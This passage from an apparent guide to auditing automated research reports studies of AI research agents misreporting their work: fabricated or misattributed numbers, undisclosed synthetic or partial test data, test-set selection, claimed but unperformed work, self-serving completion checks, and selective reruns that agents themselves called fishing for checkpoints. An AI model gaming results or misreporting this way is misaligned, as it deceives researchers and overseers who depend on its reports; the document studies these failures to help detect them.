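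A weakened baseline is harder to spot, because each line looks sensible by itself:

```
lr_mirrored = best_of(twenty_learning_rates)
lr_baseline = 0.1
```

The learning rate sets how far each update changes the classifier. Here the agent tries 20 values for the new method but leaves the baseline at its default, so the gain may come from the tuning rather than the method. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, reports a more extreme case, in which the agent leaves out a critical control condition.

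Finally, programmers often catch errors so that one bad file does not stop a long run:

```
try:
    copy = mirror(image)
except Exception:
    copy = image
```

If the mirroring function fails on greyscale pictures, this program adds an unchanged copy and moves on. On a greyscale dataset, every picture added to the augmented arm would then be a duplicate. The difference of −0.1 points on the third dataset could mean that mirroring does not help there, or that no mirroring took place. Counting the fallbacks and stopping the run if there are any would make the error visible.

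Agents sometimes write dummy or formulaic values instead of computing results from the data, and *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, has a separate failure category for this. Default values can also come from outside the agent's code. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 silent failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Of these, 52 arose in the interfaces of the underlying data services and 25 in the code that connects agents to those services. Missing data was among the most common problems.

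Agents rarely recover from silent failures, which produce no error message. In *SilentProbe* (2026), agents queried services that returned an empty result when they did not recognize a search term. In 11 of the 94 sessions that ended with an empty result, the agent tried again before answering, and none of those attempts found the data. Most answers were cautious, but in 12% of the silent failures the agent made up a figure.

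### Four failures under controlled conditions

It is hard to measure how often research systems make such errors in ordinary projects, because nobody knows the correct result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) avoids this problem by using an invented task. A program receives a sequence of colored shapes and has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The task could not have been in the language models' training data, and the researchers controlled the rule, the labels and the difficulty. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for four failures.

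The first experiment concerned *benchmark selection*, in which a system makes its method look good by testing it on easy datasets. The researchers gave the system 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked it to choose four. They gave the datasets random names and changed their order in every run, so the only clue to difficulty was the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. In a control condition, they removed these scores.

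Agent Laboratory mostly ignored how difficult the datasets were. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% without the scores. The AI Scientist-v2 favored easy datasets when the scores were visible, with 47.1% of its choices coming from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% without the scores. Naming the datasets in the plan specification prevents both problems.

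To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would match only 80% or 70% of the labels. A clearly higher score would mean it had learned from the test labels or the system had evaluated it on different data.

Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs, but both sometimes changed the data. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% accuracy limit once, scoring 71.0% after evaluating on only part of the test set. In another run it created a synthetic dataset. It disclosed neither change in its papers. The AI Scientist-v2 used partial or synthetic datasets in five runs, reported accuracies between 80.3% and 100% on them, and did not always disclose the change. However, the limit can miss leaks of test data when classifiers are poor. Several of Agent Laboratory's classifiers scored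 about 50%, no better than guessing, and could have stayed below 70% even with a sizable leak.

To test for *metric misuse*, the researchers devised two equally valid versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colors. They then reversed selected test labels so that a simple baseline scored about 3 to 5 points lower on one version, and checked whether the systems reported only the higher score.

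The researchers found no sign that the systems favored whichever metric gave the higher score, but the choices were still arbitrary. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory used only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the researchers had made it give the lower score. When the instructions listed the color metric first, Agent Laboratory used both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 used neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted measures such as the training loss.

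*Post-hoc selection* means trying many candidates and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data. Researchers normally choose between candidates using separate *validation data* and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance, then reversed the order of the test results and changed nothing else. If the systems chose by training and validation performance, their choices would stay the same.

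Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best training and validation results in 78.5% of 200 trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist-v2, the share fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. After the reversal, The AI Scientist-v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results, which had the best test result, in 49.0% of trials.

A poor test result is a sensible reason to doubt a method, but once the test data have influenced the choice, the winner's test score is no longer a fair estimate of its accuracy on new data. Both systems ran on models from 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. A stronger model would not necessarily solve the problem, because both harnesses pass the test results to the function that makes the choice. Withholding those results until after the choice would solve it for any model.

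Luo and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect the four failures. For each failure, the model judged 200 projects, half of which contained the failure, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Failure | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy from the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
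| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. With the logs and code, it found 78% of the failures but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten contained the failure, about 22% of its warnings would be correct. The leakage figure may also somewhat overstate the model's ability, because the researchers inserted the leaks by hand, and such leaks may be easier to spot than natural ones.

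### Tests that need no known answer

Someone who can run the code can test it instead of relying on reading it. The following tests require knowing how a correct program should respond to a deliberate change, but not the true effect of mirroring. The table shows which of the five toy errors each test would probably expose.

| Test | Mirroring before the split | Average of batch averages | Misspelled switch | Untuned baseline | Failed mirroring replaced by a copy |
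|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a tiny batch | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shuffle the labels | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Switch mirroring off | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Plant a known effect | No | No | Yes | No | Only with greyscale pictures |
| Change the batch size during evaluation | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Write a second implementation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent can check a classifier by training it on a tiny batch, perhaps 20 images, until it has memorized them. If it can't memorize them, the model or the training loop has a bug, such as a learning rate of zero. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) planted 17 kinds of silent bug in neural networks to see which tests would detect them. On 191 models not used to develop the tool, fitting one batch exposed 22% of the bugs, while a set of 18 quick checks exposed 78% and raised false or harmless alarms on about 6% of the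 unmodified models.

Checking that the classifier can fit a tiny batch misses any bug that still lets it memorize the batch. For example, a network that receives only half of each image can usually still memorize 20 images. Even the full set of checks covers only the model and its training step. Gwardys examined 28 reproduced bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow and found that only three were within the tool's scope. The others included crashes and, like the five toy errors, faults in data handling, metrics and settings.

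To check for leakage, the agent randomly shuffles the labels among the images and runs the whole program again. The images now contain no information about their labels, so the classifier should do no better than chance on the test data.

Suppose a classifier is tested on 400 images from four equally common classes. Chance accuracy is 25%, or 100 correct answers. The standard error, which measures the typical size of random variation, is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 0.0217, or about 2.2 percentage points. If the classifier gets 31% right, it is 6 / 2.17 ≈ 2.8 standard errors above chance. Luck alone would produce a score this high only about once in 300 tests, so the result points to leakage. Even a small leak could produce this score. If 8% of the test images had a copy in the training data, a classifier that memorized those and guessed the rest would score 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 31%.

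A score of 27% would be less than one standard error above chance, so it would not indicate whether there is a leak. The toy experiment has 2,500 test images, which reduces the standard error to 0.9 points and lets the test detect smaller leaks.

The program has to shuffle the labels before every other step. Each photograph then shares its random label with the mirror image made from it, so a model that memorizes one can label the other, even if the split separates them. If the program shuffles only the training labels after the split, the separated pairs no longer have matching labels and the check misses the leak. If the agent picks the best of 20 scripts by test accuracy, the check should repeat that selection too. With 400 test images, the winner's accuracy would average about 29% even if none of the scripts leaked. Shuffling does not expose leaks that contain no information about labels,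 such as the average brightness of the test images.

To switch the intervention off, the agent replaces the mirroring function with one that returns each image unchanged. The augmented arm then trains on two identical copies of every photograph. Both arms stop after 5,000 updates, so each arm uses every photograph 50 times, and their accuracies should differ only by the usual variation between seeds. Any larger difference has a cause other than mirroring, such as unequal learning rates.

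In an experiment that compares training with and without random mirroring of photographs as they are loaded, the agent can check the code by setting the probability of mirroring to zero. The two arms should then make identical predictions for the same seed, as long as they use the same random numbers and the software is deterministic. Code in which a misspelled switch leaves mirroring off all along would still pass this check, so the agent should also confirm that switching mirroring on changes the training images.

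A **positive control** is an experiment with a planted effect that a working program should detect. For example, the researcher could select training photographs in which every vehicle faces left and mirror the test photographs so that every vehicle faces right. The classifier then sees right-facing vehicles during training only if the mirroring works, so the augmented arm should do clearly better than the arm without mirrored copies. If it doesn't, the mirrored copies are probably not reaching the classifier. A positive control cannot expose errors that inflate the gain, such as a data leak, because they would also produce the expected improvement.

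The planted effect should be about as large as the one under study. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 24 medical prediction models to find planted flaws. It had three attempts at each model and succeeded in 69 of 72. Some of the flaws reversed the effect of a risk factor, and all three misses involved the smallest of these reversals. Similarly, a program that detects a planted gain of 20 points could still miss a gain of one point.

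**Metamorphic tests** change the input in a way that should change the output predictably, or not at all. For example, a classifier should have exactly the same accuracy whether it is evaluated in batches of 50 or 64, but code that averages the batch averages would almost certainly give different results. Gwardys found a bug this way in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used timm library. Replacing one image in a batch changed the predictions for the other images, because the code had attached information about one image to parts of another. This test would probably also have exposed Jr. AI Scientist's false gain from normalizing values within single-class batches.

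Metamorphic tests can also expose a mistaken assumption in the question. Mirroring the test images should barely affect the baseline's accuracy on cats but would sharply reduce it on handwritten letters. The drop would warn the researcher that mirrored letters need different labels. Twist and colleagues point out that finding suitable relations can take considerable knowledge of the field, and that it may be hard to tell whether a test failed because of a fault in the software or a problem with the data or method.

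A second program written independently from the same specification can expose any error that the two programs do not share. Comparing their lists of test images, first training batches and numbers of updates can reveal errors that a comparison of final accuracies would miss. *TTrace* (2025) applies this idea to training that runs across many processors. It compares values inside the network with those from a simpler single-processor version, since the training curves can look similar with and without a bug. It also calculates how much difference to expect from rounding, so that it does not flag harmless discrepancies.

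Writing a second program takes the most effort of the six tests, and a disagreement does not show which version is wrong. Samsonau cites experiments from 1997 in which independent implementations of the same algorithms agreed to only one significant figure by the end of the calculation. Agreement is also weak evidence if both programs come from the same model. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined tasks on which all five of a coding agent's fixes were wrong, and found that the five were far more alike than fixes for unrelated tasks. Some similarity is inevitable when all five address the same fault, but it is still safer to have a different model or a person write the second program from the specification without seeing the first, though this does not help if the specification is wrong.

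### Why an agent's own tests miss its errors

Coding agents often write tests for their own code, then report that all of them passed. If an agent's code computes accuracy as the average of the batch averages, and its test expects the same calculation, the wrong code will pass. The model also generates the test with the faulty code in its context, which makes it more likely to repeat the mistake.

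In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured whether language models' tests detect fewer faults when written after the code. They had five models write short programs, and kept faulty ones that ran without crashing and passed at least half of a set of reference tests. The models' own tests detected about 14% of the faults when written after the faulty code, and 25% when written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference. The study used mostly small models and deliberately chose faults that were hard to detect, so a leading model would probably do better on ordinary code.

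Such tests can also enforce a fault by requiring the code's incorrect behavior. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined tests that models wrote for 145 changes to the scientific software packages SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced a fault, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed one. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. A test that enforces a fault is especially harmful in a repair loop, because it fails when the agent corrects the fault, and the agent may put the fault back to make it pass.

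It therefore makes sense to have a separate session write the tests from the plan specification, without access to the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that taking the expected outputs from a written description improved fault detection, but people still had to check those outputs. For the toy experiment, a researcher could calculate the accuracy of ten predictions by hand and give the agent that number.

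### How well agents find silent errors

Agents have become good at tracing a known problem to its cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78% on an evaluation built around 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. Current models may well score higher, since the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has reached a capability level that GPT-6 Astra did not, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). However, somebody had already noticed and solved the 41 bugs, so the score does not measure how often an agent would find an error that nobody suspects. OpenAI also does not say how many of the bugs were silent.

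Searching code without a known symptom gives more mixed results. Samsonau's tool has a small language model answer 66 fixed questions about a program, such as whether it computes averages before splitting the data. On human-labeled notebooks, it found every case of this kind of leakage, although 35% of its warnings were false. It found none of the cases in which training and test data overlapped, as they do when the toy program mirrors before splitting. On code from a new set of scientific papers, a stronger model confirmed 54% of the warnings. The tool's model has only 8 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence of what a leading model could find. But larger models also miss many discrepancies between papers and their code. In *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), the best of 22 models detected 46.7% of the real discrepancies.

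Agents can nevertheless find errors that people have missed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit of ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark that experts had already reviewed. The audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers later confirmed, some of which had made tasks impossible to solve.

A fixed script may be the better choice for kinds of error that a researcher can list in advance. In the study of medical prediction models, a script found all 24 planted flaws, one more than the language model, and raised no false alarms. This result was almost guaranteed because its developers had designed the script for those kinds of flaw, but a researcher can likewise script the label shuffle and the switched-off comparison for every experiment. An agent can then look for errors that the scripts do not cover.

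## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

Testing the code does not show whether the numbers in the report came from that code. Even if all 30 runs in the toy experiment were flawless, the agent could still copy a baseline accuracy into the table row for mirroring. To rule this out, a reader needs the number's *provenance*, the record of which run, data and code produced it.

### 135 papers and their records

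*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' papers with the agents' own records on 15 open research problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. They also set the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. An agent received the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction and all the conditions. It had to return a new paper with its code and logs.

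The conditions fall into three groups. *Integrity* means the paper contains no invented or unverifiable claims; for example, every number traces to a log. *Completeness* means all the required files are present, and *sufficiency* means the work meets the scientist's standard. A submission has to pass every item in a group to pass the group. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times, and an item counted as passed if it passed in at least three of them.

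Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit and up to five rounds to check and improve their work. None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it. One submission was complete, and 128 lacked required files or records, such as a plan written before the runs or a training log for every seed.

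The grading is strict, since a submission failed if it missed any one of its about 18 integrity items. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of its integrity items, but only 4 of its papers passed. If up to a tenth of the items may fail, GPT-6 Astra passes 13 papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 pass 9 each. The other six agents still pass none, so their failures were not isolated.

The nine agents do not include later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These models would probably do better, because Claude Opus 5 passed no integrity checks and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed four.

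Adding up the failures by cause across the nine agents gives the following counts. One submission can appear in several rows.

| Cause of the integrity failure | Submissions, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims completed work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
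| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Baseline results are misreported | 15 |
| The code contains fixed values that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

Many of the mismatches look minor. Drawing on the judge's written reasons, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports papers that claimed 400 training epochs where the logs showed 320, or ten seeds where the agent had run nine. Such a paper describes something close to the real experiment. Whether the difference matters depends on the case, but a reader who sees only the paper cannot tell.

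### A completion check that copied the gap

To see how these failures arose, Lee and colleagues read the full working logs of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent treated a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or continued with a weaker solution when it could have fixed the problem. In 21, it cut the required work without permission.

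One of the narrow checks reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four families of mathematical functions, called kernels, at two settings, 6 and 7, but the script that launched the runs included these families only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from that script, so the list omitted four planned runs and the checker did not flag them as missing. The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews without comparing its list with the plan.

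The same mistake is easy to make in the toy experiment. If the launcher lists seeds 1 to 4 and the checker reads the launcher's list, it will report 24 of 24 runs complete. Using the list in the plan specification instead would show that only 24 of the 30 planned runs are complete.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not go back when its results fell short. It was developing a new way to describe the surroundings of atoms in metals. The method beat the baseline when fitted to 80% of the data but lost when fitted to all of it. It also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three additional materials. The agent acknowledged all of this, then wrote the paper around these outcomes and checked that its records were complete. A reader of that paper would at least learn about the shortfalls. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, saw similar behavior when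 they gave agents six days to work on the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but failed to abandon dead ends, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

In *Into the Unknown*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no clear relation between the length of a run and its integrity score after controlling for the agent and the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the longest median run, at 19.5 hours compared with 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra, but passed no integrity checks.

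### Fabricated and misattributed numbers

An unsupported number may be *fabricated*, meaning that no experiment produced it, or *misattributed*, meaning that it exists in the agent's files but comes from a different experiment, metric or run than the one reported. Better links between reports and result files would prevent most misattribution, but they may not prevent fabrication, because an agent that invents results can also invent the files.

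To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files only as some other quantity, and 6 did not appear as a result at all. The sample overrepresented numbers that were easy to trace. After weighting to correct for this, about 81% of the unsupported numbers were in the files but had the wrong source.

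| What went wrong | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation of the error in a different run |
| Wrong arm | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | The error of a different arm |
| Setting, not result | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |
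| Unrelated line | An overhead factor of 1.57 | A timer that read 1.57 seconds |

Agents also reported the result from a single seed as the average over several seeds. In the toy experiment, this would mean reporting the accuracy for seed 3 as the mean over all five seeds.

Some of the six missing numbers were quoted from earlier papers, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them. The six are therefore not necessarily fabricated.

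An older benchmark, MLR-Bench, is often cited for a similar percentage. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, it found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases it inspected, in which coding agents did open-ended machine-learning research. That figure combines invented results with real results that a faulty procedure had made worthless. The 81% is a share of unsupported numbers, so it does not measure how many numbers are unsupported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' weighted figures imply that about a third of the numbers were unsupported in the papers they kept for their final test. The MLR-Bench figure is comparable to the 84% of submissions that failed on integrity in *Into the Unknown*, although the two benchmarks used different tasks, models and criteria.

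### Why finding a number in the files proves little

Searching the agent's files for a reported number is an obvious way to check it, but the search can find a match by chance even if the agent made the number up. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 0.844, and the files contain 5,000 unrelated results spread evenly over the 1,000 three-decimal values from 0.000 to 0.999. Each result has a 0.999 chance of being some other value, so the chance that none of the 5,000 is 0.844 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The search therefore has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one match.

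With only 500 unrelated results, the probability of at least one chance match is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. Each extra decimal place makes a chance match with any one result ten times less likely, so 0.8437 would have the same 39% probability of matching at least one of 5,000 unrelated results. It therefore helps to report more digits than the reader needs, at least in the files that accompany the paper.

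Real results are not spread evenly, but chance matches are just as much of a problem in practice. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of 1,351 reported numbers to make them wrong, then searched the agent's files for the altered values. About 88% of them matched something. The search also accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that human labellers had found unsupported.

These chance matches also weaken the finding that most unsupported numbers are misattributed. If an agent invented a plausible number, it would probably match some unrelated entry, and the labellers would then have counted it as misattributed. Before weighting, 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) had such a match, almost the same rate as for the deliberately altered values. The count alone is therefore not enough to establish that the agents copied these numbers from the wrong place.

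The individual cases are better evidence. A baseline's fidelity that appears in the new method's row looks like a copying error, but the overhead factor that matched a timer could easily be a coincidence. The judge also found almost no code with hard-coded invented values. Misattribution is probably common, but the four-in-five figure is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement.

### Matching a number to its source

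Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for the source of a number as well as its value. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

The checker first collects the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It stores each number with the words around it or, if the number is in a table, with the row label, column header and caption. It then collects the numbers in the agent's result files, along with the file path and field names that lead to each one. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because a number the agent wrote in a note is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

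For each number in the paper, the checker finds all the recorded values that round to it, leaving out bulk data such as long lists of raw measurements. It scores each match by how many words the two contexts share:

score = shared words / √(words in either context × words in the paper's context)

Suppose a table in the toy paper has 84.4% in the row "mirrored" and the column "mean accuracy", under the caption "dataset2". If the files contain 0.844 under "dataset2/mirrored/mean_accuracy", the table labels and the path contain the same four words, so the score is 4/√(4 × 4) = 1.

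If the agent copied the number from "dataset2/baseline/seed3/accuracy" by mistake, the wrong source would still pass this step. The two contexts, which have six and four words, share "dataset2" and "accuracy", so the score is 2/√(6 × 4), or about 0.41. The checker requires only 0.12, because real sentences contain many words that do not appear in field names.

The last step compares the number with *decoys*, altered copies of it that keep the same context. The checker raises and lowers the number by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last digit, which here gives ten decoys from 83.4 to 85.4. It scores each decoy the same way and certifies the original number only if that number scores higher than all ten.

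If the baseline runs with seeds 1 and 2 had accuracies of 84.0% and 84.8%, two decoys would match them and also score 0.41. The checker would not certify the miscopied 84.4, but it would still certify a correct 84.4 with a score of 1. If no other baseline accuracy matched a decoy, however, the checker would certify the wrong number.

One of the real papers reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was 0.87487 in the field "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, higher than any decoy's score. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a training setting with a score of only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number.

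The word score accounts for most of the reduction in misattribution. Adding it to the search for values raised the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. The decoys add no precision on the human-labelled numbers, but they guard against coincidental matches. They cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

### What a missing certificate means

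The complete checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. On papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues held out for a final test, 27 of 29 certified results were traceable. They fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they probably didn't tune the checker to fit the labels. Their own team did all the labelling, but without seeing the checker's verdicts.

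The checker achieves this precision with low coverage, settling only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper. Of the 126 results that it did not certify, 80 (63%) were traceable, so the lack of certification alone is not enough reason to reject a number.

The checker fails to verify some correct numbers. A sentence that reports several results contains many words that belong to the other results, which lowers the score. Sometimes the wrong log line shares more words with the sentence than the true source does. In a dense grid of similar results, the decoys can match as well as the real value. A person therefore has to check any number marked "not verified", and an agent that uses vague field names will leave more numbers to check.

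A language model can do part of this work. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognized 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among the numbers not used in tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were correct. A sensible procedure is to trust the numbers the checker accepts and use the model to sort the rest for human review.

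The problem would be easier to avoid when the agent writes the report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values directly from result files with descriptive field names, so the agent never retypes a number. In the toy paper, a command in the text would fetch "dataset2/mirrored/mean_accuracy" and print 84.4. The agent could still name the wrong field, but a reviewer would see the mistake in the command.

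A certificate only confirms where a number came from. If the toy agent trained one arm twice as long as the other, the checker would still certify both accuracies.

### How far the verdicts depend on the judge

The count of 114 integrity failures comes from a single judge, GPT-6 Astra, which graded its own papers as well as its competitors'. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Claude passed 7 that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed 1 that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

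If the new judge treated all 114 failures as it treated those in the sample, about 80 would still fail. This rough estimate suggests that most of the papers have integrity problems under either judge, and that the exact count is hard to interpret unless the judge is named.

There is little evidence that GPT-6 Astra leads because it judged itself. Claude Opus 5.5 also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, failing them on 1.3% of integrity items, compared with 8.1% for Anthropic's models and 23.9% for the open-weight ones. Compared with the official judge, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's models. That could be favoritism, but the difference in leniency between developers was small enough to be chance, and OpenAI's models had so few failures to begin with that a more lenient judge could hardly have reduced them.

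Nobody has established which judge assesses integrity more accurately. Lee and colleagues compared the official judge with the scientists who had set the problems, and its verdicts on whether a paper had met its goal matched all 41 of the scientists' verdicts. But they did not ask the scientists to trace the papers' numbers through the logs.

The checker allows a separate comparison of the agents that does not rely on a model's opinion. Across the 99 submissions where it could run and found numbers to check, it certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. The averages for the other seven agents were between 8% and 17%. The GPT-6 Astra figure is based on only four papers.

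Claude Opus 5.5 is an outlier because it had high integrity scores but only 14% of its numbers were certified. The judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria to each paper, so it may have checked the headline results and missed problems elsewhere. Some of the uncertified numbers were traceable but were in crowded sentences, while others appeared in no file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of the model's numbers to test it.

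### Real runs, selectively reported

A number with a complete provenance record can still mislead, because the record does not show how many other runs the agent left out. The best of many results is partly luck, as in a tree search. If the agent trains the mirrored arm with 20 seeds and the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best accuracy will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true mean. The average of the same 20 runs would be unbiased, with a typical error of 0.22 standard deviations (1/√20).

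| Equal runs, of which the agent reports the best | Average inflation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If mirroring has no effect and the best of 20 mirrored runs is compared with a single baseline run, the mirrored arm has a 20/21 chance of winning, or about 95%, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the best.

Picking the best run separately on each dataset makes the inflation worse. In the toy experiment, choosing one seed for all three datasets raises the average accuracy by 1.87/√3, or about 1.08 standard deviations, because good luck on one dataset tends to cancel bad luck on another. Choosing a seed separately for each dataset raises the average by 1.87 standard deviations.

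*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that did much the same thing in a real project. Its test, InnovationEval, measures whether an agent can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers it has not seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, and according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, they submitted the best result for each dataset.

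Both models recognized in their logs that this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the metrics. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

Closer inspection confirmed little of the claimed progress. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain in the human paper, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. They think the reruns were probably reward hacking, but do not rule out confusion. The results come from one task, so they do not show how often agents select results in this way.

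Newer models raised a different attribution problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from the human paper, which it had probably seen in training. Its write-up did not mention the paper or say that the method was based on existing work. Searching the result files would not have exposed this, because the numbers came from the agent's own runs.

The claim-to-evidence checker would not detect selective reporting either, since the best of 20 runs has a log, a seed and a configuration like any other. If the harness keeps a list of every run the agent starts, and the agent cannot edit that list, a reader can detect selective reporting by comparing the list with the plan specification. In the toy experiment, if the list showed 45 runs, the 15 beyond the plan would need an explanation.

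### Correct numbers with a wrong explanation

The text can explain the numbers wrongly even when they are correct and complete. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) asked coding agents to find a way to tell muons from electrons in a simulated detector, which sits in ice and records the flashes of light these particles cause. The agents had to work out whether the light's arrival times could identify the particle.

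Three agents measured what share of the light arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. With the particle 10 meters away, the share was about 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial flash.

Their own data showed the opposite. Within the first nanosecond, 37% of the light from muons had arrived, compared with 17% of the light from electrons. The agents' measure was misleading because it depended on how long each event lasted. Electrons produced more light at this distance, including a few late arrivals that stretched the event, so most of the light fell into the first quarter of the event. At 25 meters, where less light reached the detector, the shares were 51% for both particles and the method stopped working, which a physicist who relied on the explanation would not have expected.

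In another trial, Eulig gave five agents a false hint that electrons would have the larger share of early light. All five checked the hint against the data and rejected it. But one then chose a different measure, the overall spread of arrival times, and defended it by claiming that the muon's path alone spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. The agent evidently did not check this claim as carefully as it had checked the hint, because its own table gave a total spread of 6.73 nanoseconds.

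Eulig found results that looked right but had wrong explanations in 4 of 20 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 with two other models. These rates come from a few trials on a single task, and Claude Opus 4.6 has several successors, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents in other fields.

Two checks caught all seven cases, but they have not yet been shown to work on cases from other studies. The first tests the agent's claim, as worded, in a neighboring condition that the claim covers, here a different distance. It works when the agent has generalized too far, and it does not require knowing the right answer. The second recalculates the result with a measure known to be correct, but such a measure is rarely available in new research.

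In the toy experiment, the sentence "Mirroring improves accuracy" fails the first of these checks on the third dataset. Twist and colleagues want every claim linked to the results that support it, so that anyone who finds a contradiction or later corrects a result can find the sentences that depend on it. If someone found that the third dataset contained mislabeled handwritten letters, the link would lead them to the reported average. Without that dataset, the average gain would be 1.85 points instead of 1.2, and the sentence would have to say that it applies to two datasets.

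## Auditing a finished piece of automated research

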